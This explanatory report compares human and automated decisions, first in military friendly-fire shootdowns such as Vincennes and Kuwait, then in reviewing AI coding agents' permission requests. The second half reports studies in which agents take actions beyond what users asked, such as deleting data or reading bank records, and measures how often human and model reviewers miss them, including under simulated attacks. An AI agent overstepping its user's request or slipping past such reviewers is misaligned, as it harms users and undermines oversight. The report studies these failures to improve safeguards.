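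The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG deployment* (Breaking Defense, 2025) quotes their judgement that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose and The Washington Times give the same wording, but The War Zone has "neither responsible nor prudent". "Reasonable" is probably correct, because three outlets report it and it fits the investigators' test of whether the shots made sense given all the information available to the captain.

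The investigators took the faulty equipment into account in their finding. The War Zone quotes them as citing the condition of the ship's IFF and Link 16 and the poor proficiency of its crew and the wider force, and adding that the captain had been able to understand and mitigate both problems. They held him responsible partly because he should have allowed for equipment known to be unreliable, for instance by demanding other evidence before firing at an unknown track.

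The argument is fair only to the extent that the captain could have known about the problems. He could reasonably have known that his ship's IFF often failed. He was less able to know that it was failing at that moment, because his watch team didn't know and information about system failures had not properly reached senior people. The investigators partly accepted this, describing him as constrained by earlier decisions "both in and beyond his control".

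When the Navy released the investigation, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". It involved interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange and match information. The Navy had also found other faults in Aegis software. A second officer said it had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct Aegis deficiencies in general, a figure that does not show what the IFF correction alone cost. The work was unfinished in December 2025, when the first officer described the Navy as "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software faults.

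The captain and the software can both be blamed, because the shootdown may have needed both mistakes. Working IFF would probably have labelled the jets as friendly, and even without that label they could have landed safely if the captain had decided more cautiously. More than 30 US surface warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region, and the IFF problem was not confined to Gettysburg, yet in these accounts only Gettysburg shot down a US jet. This suggests that the software fault was not enough by itself to cause a shootdown. But it is weak evidence that the other crews were better, since few of them may have faced the same combination of faults, returning jets and recent missile attacks.

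The two explanations lead to different remedies. Replacing a captain changes the judgement on only one ship, whereas correcting the software removes a hazard from every ship that has the fault. Treating the finding against the captain as a full explanation could have left other crews with the same unreliable information, but blaming only the software would have done nothing about the poor handover or the unanswered calls to stop.

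The Navy pursued both kinds of remedy. It started 15 training initiatives, led by its centre for surface and mine warfare. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander at the time of the shootdown, also accepted some responsibility. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and skills. He added that a correct assessment would have encouraged more questioning and better backup.

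The consequences for individuals are less clear. Marine Corps Times writes that Hodges "was relieved from his post" in January 2025, but in the Navy this can mean a routine handover or a dismissal. Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025) reports that the Navy described the change as regular and on schedule, and that Hodges had held the post for about two years. A senior officer said the Navy had taken "accountability actions" against the operators involved but refused to publish them.

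Details of the shootdown had already appeared on social media, and investigators attributed the leaks to aircrew who were upset that nobody seemed to be held accountable or to be preventing a repeat. The software corrections partly address the concern about a repeat. The team on Gettysburg most needed to know that IFF had stopped working, but in its published remarks the Navy does not mention whether Aegis now alerts a watch team when that happens.

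## Shootdowns attributed to people rather than machines

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Hawley and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the decision to fire. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes already had that control in 1988, when they shot down an airliner. A Kuwaiti fighter pilot apparently had it in March 2026, when three US jets went down over Kuwait. In December 2026 a US aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, though investigators have published little about why.

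### The airliner that USS Vincennes shot down

On 3 July 1988 Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two surface-to-air missiles, killing all 290 people on board. This was not friendly fire, because the airliner did not belong to the United States or an ally, but the crew had misclassified an airliner as a fighter and misidentified civilians as an enemy.

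Vincennes had an older version of Aegis, the air defence system that USS Gettysburg used in 2024. *Machine Failing* says the US Navy's investigation, the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data. Its altitude readings showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, which suggested an attack. The Navy and Congress concluded that human error, including the effects of stress, was the main cause.

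An invented example shows how much could depend on that one reading. In it, the odds that the aircraft is attacking are 1 to 4 before anyone checks the altitude, and 80 per cent of attacking aircraft descend in such approaches, compared with 5 per cent of airliners. As with a missing IFF reply, the reading multiplies the odds by how many times likelier it is from an attacker than from an airliner. A descent therefore raises the odds to 1/4 × 80/5 = 4, or an 80 per cent chance of an attack, while a climb lowers them to 1/4 × 20/95, or about a 5 per cent chance. A captain who applied the same standard of proof in both cases could reasonably fire after a report of a descent and hold fire after a report of a climb.

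The Vincennes crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on the radar screen and the decision to fire, and the correct altitude was in their ship's computer. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had about one minute and no working source of information that could have revealed their mistake.

### How a climb became a descent

The Navy and Congress attributed the error to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect a particular event unconsciously ignore or misread evidence that does not fit it. The Vincennes crew expected an Iranian air attack, and a descending fighter fitted that expectation.

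The display made such a mistake harder to notice. Aegis showed altitude but not how fast it was changing, so controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. The arithmetic is easy, but people who already believe that an aircraft is diving towards them have little reason to do it. An indicator showing a climb would have contradicted the crew's belief even if nobody had thought to question it.

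Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had argued for such an indicator in the mid-1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system, and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss over the issue. The Navy had little chance to take his side because, by Jaffe's account, its representatives met with RCA only once, for a few hours, after RCA sent the Navy the software requirements document.

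Another possible explanation is that the crew mistook the aircraft's range for its altitude. The range of an approaching aircraft keeps falling, so this mistake would have made the aircraft appear to descend steadily.

Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway reconstructed how the Vincennes crew may have received the wrong aircraft's altitude. Vincennes was following the airliner as track 4474, while USS Sides, a ship operating with it, had entered the same aircraft as track 4131. Aegis may have automatically switched the airliner to 4131 and then given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If so, when the Vincennes crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

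If this is what happened, the finding that Aegis supplied accurate data needs qualification. The system had the right altitude for each aircraft, but the crew were using a track number that no longer referred to the airliner. Dotterway blamed the poor interface between Aegis and its operators, and *Machine Failing* argues that the system should have alerted them when it changed a track number.

The explanations differ in what they imply about the missing indicator:

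| Explanation | What the crew had in front of them | Would a rate-of-change indicator have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| They expected an attack | Correct altitudes, which they ignored or misread | Probably, though people can ignore an indicator too |
| They had too much information and a poor display | Correct altitudes, but no direct sign of a climb | Yes |
| They read range as altitude | Correct figures for both | Probably, because it would have contradicted the apparent descent |
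| The track number had changed | The altitude of a different aircraft | No, because it would have correctly shown that aircraft descending |

Later researchers disputed the Navy's emphasis on expectation and thought information overload and unwieldy displays were more likely causes. The changed track number would best explain why several people reported a descent, since anyone who looked up 4474 would have got the same wrong aircraft, but people may also have repeated one another's mistake. Expectation could still have contributed, because a crew who feared an attack would have been more willing to accept a wrong altitude, whatever its source.

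Inexperience may also have contributed. The operators had seldom used Aegis under great stress, and Newsweek reported that one tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. The Navy's tests probably did not show how crews would cope with an ambiguous aircraft. The General Accounting Office, which audits US government programmes, found that crews could work out roughly when and from where a test threat would come, in a report based on interviews from before the shootdown.

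The finding of human error also depended on what investigators examined. *Machine Failing* counted more than 70 references to the ship's captain, Will Rogers III, in the Navy's 153-page report and none to RCA, the developer. The count is crude evidence, since any inquiry into a decision to fire will mention the captain often. But a report that never mentions the developer is unlikely to have explained why the display lacked the indicator Jaffe wanted.

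More human control over Aegis would not have corrected the crew's belief about the altitude. A warning that the recorded altitudes contradicted their report might have corrected it, unless they were looking at the wrong track. Aegis's accurate altitudes do not show that it should have made the decision, because altitude is only part of identifying an aircraft and a fighter can also climb.

### Three American jets over Kuwait

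The US Air Force lost three F-15E Strike Eagles over Kuwait on the third day of the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. All six aircrew ejected and survived. US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gives the time as 11.03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March, which was just after 7 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait, so sources use both dates.

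The statement attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean a fighter or a missile battery. Jennings (2026) noted in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject* that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait's defence ministry said which unit had fired.

Many people assumed that a Patriot battery was responsible for the shootdown in Kuwait. On 5 March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described this as the general consensus and treated the shootdown as a warning about military software. The article cited the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 but had no evidence that software had failed in Kuwait. It also acknowledged that an F-15 looks quite different from a ballistic missile on military sensors, and that anonymous sources had blamed a fighter jet.

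Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which a US official said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles at the American jets. The newspaper cautioned that the official cause could change. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine had a similar account from people familiar with the matter, though the magazine and the newspaper may have spoken to the same people.

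Videos posted online give this version some independent support. One shows an F-15E flying straight and level until a fairly small explosion. The Aviationist considers this consistent with a heat-seeking Sidewinder missile, which has a warhead of about 9 kilograms, compared with 20 to 40 for the radar-guided missiles an F/A-18 might carry. A radar-guided missile would also have set off a warning in the F-15E's cockpit, but the crew might not have noticed a Sidewinder. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) reports that a later video shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. Nobody has confirmed that the footage is authentic, but together with the anonymous accounts it makes a fighter a much more likely cause than a Patriot battery.

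It is harder to explain why a pilot would fire. Both types of aircraft carry IFF equipment, and a fault or a wrong code could have prevented a friendly reply. But The Aviationist points out that standard Western procedures require a pilot who gets no friendly reply to identify the aircraft by eye.

The fighter's own equipment would not have established whether the target was friendly. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that once the pilot selects a Sidewinder, the radar locks on to a target and points the missile at it. A "shoot" cue appears if the missile can reach the target, and the pilot then presses the trigger. The cue concerns range and movement, so it can be correct even when the target is friendly. Pressing the trigger confirms the shot, but the pilot has to judge whose aircraft it is.

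The former pilot had "genuinely no idea" how anyone could make this mistake. His best guess was that a ground controller had wrongly directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the jets and the latter had "seen what he wanted to see", though he thought even this was barely plausible. He could imagine one accidental launch, but not three.

Newdick also considered it highly improbable that a pilot would misidentify three aircraft in a row at close range. That would be true if the pilot identified each aircraft afresh before firing. But the three mistakes need not have been independent, because a pilot who wrongly decides that a whole formation is hostile has made only one mistake. The failed checks in the Tornado case were not independent either. This makes three shots less surprising, though it does not explain the original error.

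In 1994 two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after a visual misidentification, killing 26 people.

The Kuwaitis also had reason to expect an attack. Another of the Wall Street Journal's sources said that several Iranian drones had recently entered Kuwaiti airspace, that one had killed six US service members, and that Kuwaiti officials were on edge when radar detected more aircraft approaching. A US Army investigation later found that a drone had evaded defence systems and killed six soldiers in Kuwait early in the war, probably in the same attack, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). Defenders who have just let a real threat through are likely to fire sooner at the next unknown aircraft.

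Iranian state television broadcast another version on 17 June, in an interview with three men whose faces were obscured (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). The men claimed to have bombed Camp Buehring, a US Army base in Kuwait, from two F-5 fighters flying below 50 feet, and to have confused the Kuwaitis so much that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es. CENTCOM had mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft, so a raid is plausible. But the men's claim adds little support to the story of the Kuwaiti fighter, because they did not explain how they knew who had fired and the story had already been public for more than three months.

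In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated without qualification that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the three jets. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a list compiled from public sources and updated on 5 October, still recorded only "friendly fire", without giving a cause or saying who fired. Even if a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, faulty IFF or a misleading radar picture may have contributed.

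### The F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot survived. Two days later CENTCOM gave the US military's first public explanation, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iran had launched drones and missiles towards commercial ships and American forces.

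An unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the F-16 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). It was unclear whether they had hit it directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). People familiar with the incident said that the aircraft that fired was believed to be an F-16 too, and that both were defending ships and US forces (Gordon, 2026, *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*). CENTCOM has not confirmed this, and its investigation continues.

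On the day of the CENTCOM statement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Like the old term, the new one doesn't specify the cause, which could be a pilot's misjudgement, a wrong instruction from a controller or an equipment fault. The loss of the F-16 is evidence that one US aircraft brought down another, but investigators have not yet published enough to show whether human judgement was at fault.

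### Why the cases cannot show which arrangement is safer

The Vincennes shootdown shows that human control alone does not prevent misidentification, because people can introduce a mistake even when the machine's data is right. The Kuwait case probably shows the same, though the evidence is weaker because its cause has not been published.

It would be a much stronger claim that people make such mistakes more often than automated systems do, or less often. That would require a rate for each arrangement:

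rate of wrongful attacks = friendly or civilian aircraft attacked ÷ friendly or civilian aircraft encountered

Suppose human decisions lead to three wrongful shootdowns in 30,000 encounters, and automated decisions lead to two in 2,000. Human decisions caused more shootdowns, but their rate is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for automated decisions. For the real cases, only the number of shootdowns is available, not the number of encounters. Investigators write reports about aircraft that were shot down, but a pilot who looks again and holds fire may leave no public record.

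A fair comparison would also have to count the missiles and drones that each arrangement let through, since a defence that never fires never hits a friendly aircraft. It would have to compare similar targets too, because commanders tend to use automatic modes against ballistic missiles and leave decisions about aircraft to people. A difference in the rates could therefore reflect the targets rather than whether a person or a machine decided to fire.

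## How well people review AI agents' requests for permission

Human and automated decisions are easier to compare for AI agents than for air defences, because researchers can show the same requests to people and to a model reviewer and count how many each stops. Anthropic did this with more than a thousand people before it made its model reviewer the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

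Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

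A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer stops. The testers stopped the harmful command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The model reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, a catch rate of 89 per cent.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The model's catch rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it may not be the whole explanation. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who click without reading get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been more careless from the start.

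With so many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way. It is much less certain that they behaved like programmers at work. They had no stake in the code, and a person who knows that a computer exists only for a test may reasonably think a destructive command on it can't hurt anyone. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated might have made some testers more careful than usual. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in its chart. The difference matters because someone who can't read shell commands will not recognise a dangerous one.

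Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the dangerous commands may have resembled those its engineers had designed the reviewer to block. The published results don't include how often either reviewer stopped a safe command during the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

These limits make 13.6 per cent a poor estimate of how often a programmer would stop a dangerous command on their own computer. The limits are less likely to have changed whether the model caught more commands than the testers, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many to match it.

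### What a person adds to the model reviewer

The model blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped 6 that the model allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. The model alone stopped 89.0 per cent. In general:

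combined catch rate = model's catch rate + (model's miss rate × share of the model's misses that people catch)

Testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the model missed, about 5 per cent, compared with nearly 15 per cent of those it blocked. If their errors had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, or 13.6 per cent, and a shortfall this large would occur in fewer than one such study in 100. The likely reason for it is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and models. However, Anthropic does not say how many different commands the testers saw, and if there were only a few, one or two deceptive ones could account for the shortfall.

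This overlap made the second opinion less useful, as a similar overlap did when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile. But in this experiment the testers' low catch rate mattered more. If they had caught 16 of the model's misses, the combined catch rate would have risen only to 90.5 per cent. A person who caught 60 per cent of those misses would have raised it to nearly 96 per cent.

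The six extra stops could still be worthwhile if one of them saved a company's data. But if each session had 50 prompts, the testers would have answered more than 50,000 prompts to stop those six commands. In ordinary work, where most sessions presumably contain nothing dangerous, people would have to answer even more prompts for each dangerous command they stopped.

Adding a person can even make the result worse. Suppose the model asks a person about every command it would block, and the person's answer is final. If people then behave as the testers did, the commands that get stopped are only those to which both object:

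| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Model alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either can stop a command | 943 | 89.6% |
| Model flags a command, and the person decides | 137 | 13.0% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a person who sees only flagged commands has fewer to read and more reason to read them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with people who do not work in software. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. In one group of 44, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 that overreached, to the participant.

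The participants approved 46 per cent of those seven. A second group of 34 people decided on all 18 actions themselves and approved 40 per cent. The model had picked out every action that deserved a refusal, yet people with its help refused no more of them than people without it. The prompts described each action without recommending an answer, so a prompt that gave the model's reason for concern might have done better. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person might welcome a 12-dollar travel insurance policy they had not requested.

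In Claude Code, a blocked agent can ask the user for approval, and the user's answer is final. Anthropic does not allow this for some actions. For example, the reviewer in auto mode never approves sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, having reported 93 per cent in March. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users click through them by reflex.

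A high approval rate alone does not prove that a user is careless, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1 command in 100 is dangerous. One user reads every prompt and rejects all the dangerous commands, along with 2 per cent of the safe ones. Another reads nothing and rejects 3 per cent of prompts at random. Both approve about 97 per cent of prompts, but the second user catches only about 3 per cent of the dangerous commands.

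The comparison with plans does not settle the matter either. A plan describes in plain language what the agent intends to do, and a user may reject it because they prefer a different approach rather than because it is dangerous. Users also see it just after setting the task, when they are probably still paying attention. The 39 per cent rejection rate shows that users will object when they have an opinion, but not that they should reject anywhere near that share of commands.

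Combined with the experiment, though, the approval rate gives a rough idea of what a user's approval is worth. Testers approved 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands. If they approved safe ones as often as ordinary users approve prompts, the calculation used for the Patriot crews gives:

odds that a command is safe, after approval = odds before × (0.97 ÷ 0.864) = odds before × 1.12

Such an approval is hardly any evidence of safety. The model allowed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands and, in an earlier test, 99.6 per cent of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. With those figures, the model's permission multiplies the odds that an action is safe by about nine.

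By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5 per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether those two shares refer to all users or only to those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off. Auto mode suspends the broadest of the users' rules while it runs, because they would otherwise keep the riskiest commands from reaching the reviewer.

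Rules like these are better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate is, because a user has to act to create one. They don't prove recklessness, since somebody working in a sandbox may lose little by allowing everything, and a user can stop approving each step but still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that experienced users let the agent approve more of its own actions but also interrupt it more often. They seem to step in when needed instead of checking every action beforehand.

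Programmers' own accounts suggest that their attention varies with the request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skim them and 21 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77 per cent said they check more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain wider privileges.

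If that is how people behave, approving routine requests almost automatically is a sensible way to save attention for the dangerous ones. But testers in the experiment approved most of the swapped commands even though they were clearly dangerous, which gives reason to doubt that people do this reliably. The survey measured people's beliefs about their own habits, and those beliefs may be too flattering.

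This kind of fatigue predates AI agents. Salerno and colleagues cite research finding that people paid less attention to browser warnings and security dialogues after repeated exposure, an effect called habituation. Studies of Android phones found that few users read or understood the permissions listed when they installed an app. However, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2013 showing that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design. A low catch rate with one kind of prompt therefore does not establish a limit for all prompts.

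### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

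Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those in which users approved actions manually contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

The difference could come partly from how the safety systems choose which sessions to flag. If they flag attempts as well as actual damage, auto mode would add many flagged sessions in which the reviewer blocked the action and no harm occurred. For example, if each mode produced six seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 95 sessions in manual mode and 250 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, as reported, even though the amount of harm was the same. Anthropic does not publish the session counts needed to rule this out.

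Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, serious accidents will be concentrated in manual sessions even if people review well. The data could also be biased in the other direction, because people leave auto mode running for hours, which gives the agent more chances to do damage. The session data is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

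### What independent studies found

Researchers outside Anthropic have mostly measured higher catch rates. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which would have broken a restriction the user had set. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect the automatic checks missed. The programmers had to find and fix the defect, which is harder than refusing a command.

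| Study | What people had to catch | How often it occurred | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A dangerous command | Once per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | In one task out of three | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | A request that broke the user's restriction | In half the requests | 45% |
| Yan, every action reviewed by a person | An action beyond the user's request | In 7 actions out of 18 | 60% |

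The studies differ in too many ways for any single cause to explain the gaps between their results. But participants did by far the worst when what they had to catch was rare. Dangerous commands are also rare in ordinary use, so Anthropic's set-up was more realistic in that respect, although its testers cared less about the outcome than a real user would.

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had secretly set up to act against them. The participants did not know that the study concerned security, and only 8.6 per cent noticed that anything was wrong. This figure is not directly comparable with the 13.6 per cent figure, because the participants were using the agent's work rather than answering permission prompts, but it suggests that people seldom notice problems they are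 not expecting.

People approve some unsafe requests because they lack information. Hossain and colleagues showed four groups of 20 people different versions of an agent's permission requests. The first group saw an ordinary prompt and approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests, while the second also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43 per cent. The third group saw all of this plus the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done, and approved 33 per cent. The fourth group saw the same facts as the third, arranged to show what the action would complete, and approved 24 per cent.

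The last step may be partly due to chance, because the groups were small. The overall trend is clearer and suggests that many people who approve an unsafe request would refuse it if they could see what was wrong with it. The extra information also made people somewhat more reluctant to approve legitimate requests, and it raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33 seconds with the best one. At 100 prompts a day, 33 seconds each adds up to 55 minutes.

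Better presentation doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer display of an agent's steps and tested it with 12 people. With this display, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Dissanayake and colleagues saw similar overconfidence. In 34 of the 43 cases where programmers missed the hidden defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers' confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that they have checked enough.

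Programmers who were used to working with agents caught no more defects than those who weren't, but those who knew the programming language better did catch more. Beginners in the language found 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers found 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven people.

Seeing the agent fail made programmers more alert only briefly. They caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Eleven cases are too few to show how fast attention fades, but they suggest that one success can be enough to restore trust.

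It is less clear that fewer prompts would restore attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a mathematical model, not tested on people, in which each prompt uses up some of a person's limited attention, so asking too often makes them worse at reviewing what matters. In Yan's experiment, participants who set their own rules in advance received about 11 prompts on average and approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while those who received all 18 prompts approved 40 per cent. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already protected themselves. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not contradict the decline that Anthropic found after 50.

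People can still help somewhat by watching an agent work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched recordings of a web agent doing tasks on sites with manipulative designs, and could skip ahead if they disagreed with its actions. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

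### The commands the model allowed

An 89 per cent catch rate misses about one dangerous command in nine. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made this objection the day after the announcement, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's. He accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

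The number of dangerous commands that get through also depends on how many agents propose:

dangerous commands that run = dangerous commands proposed × share that the reviewer misses

The testers missed 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands and the model missed 11 per cent, so the model's advantage would disappear if using it led agents to propose nearly eight times as many. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions, but that figure doesn't measure how much more work it does. Anthropic says business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. If dangerous proposals grew in the same proportion, the model would still let through far fewer than the testers did.

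But the 11 per cent applies only to clearly dangerous commands, and other tests of the same reviewer give very different results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested it in the spring on requests where the user's aim was clear but the exact target or scope was not. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it for Anthropic with simulated attacks. Anthropic then improved it, and Apollo tested it again.

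| Test of Claude Code's model reviewer | What it had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what staff had wanted | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions beyond the scope of deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Simulated attacks | 7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

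Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because they chose requests that would be hard to judge. More than a third of the actions they examined were edits to files inside the project, which the reviewer is designed not to check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70 per cent of those it should have blocked and blocked 32 per cent of the acceptable ones. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, so the figures may no longer hold, but they show how much a catch rate depends on the cases a tester picks.

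The 17 per cent in the first row partly reflects Anthropic's choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The reviewer's quick first filter missed only 6.6 per cent of the dangerous actions, but it also blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. The slower second step cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but let more dangerous actions through. Designers of air defences face the same trade-off when they tighten the criteria for classifying an object as a missile.

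In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The model has to infer what the user meant, which the user already knows. Anthropic collected the 52 actions partly from sessions in which an employee had refused permission, so people evidently stop some actions that the model would allow.

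The experiment may understate what a person can add, mainly because the testers had not chosen the task and knew nothing about the project that the model did not. They could only judge whether a command looked dangerous. A user who pays attention could catch more than 5 per cent of the model's misses, because the user's errors and the model's would have different causes.

Knowing what they asked for does not help users spot a command that looks right but has an unexpected effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that a standard command for rebuilding a program can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the project's files. They created pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where only one task in each pair did damage. With an OpenAI model as the reviewer, Claude Code's auto mode let 63 per cent of the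 dangerous tasks end in harm. That result does not measure Anthropic's own reviewer, but any reviewer, human or machine, who reads only the command cannot tell the two tasks apart.

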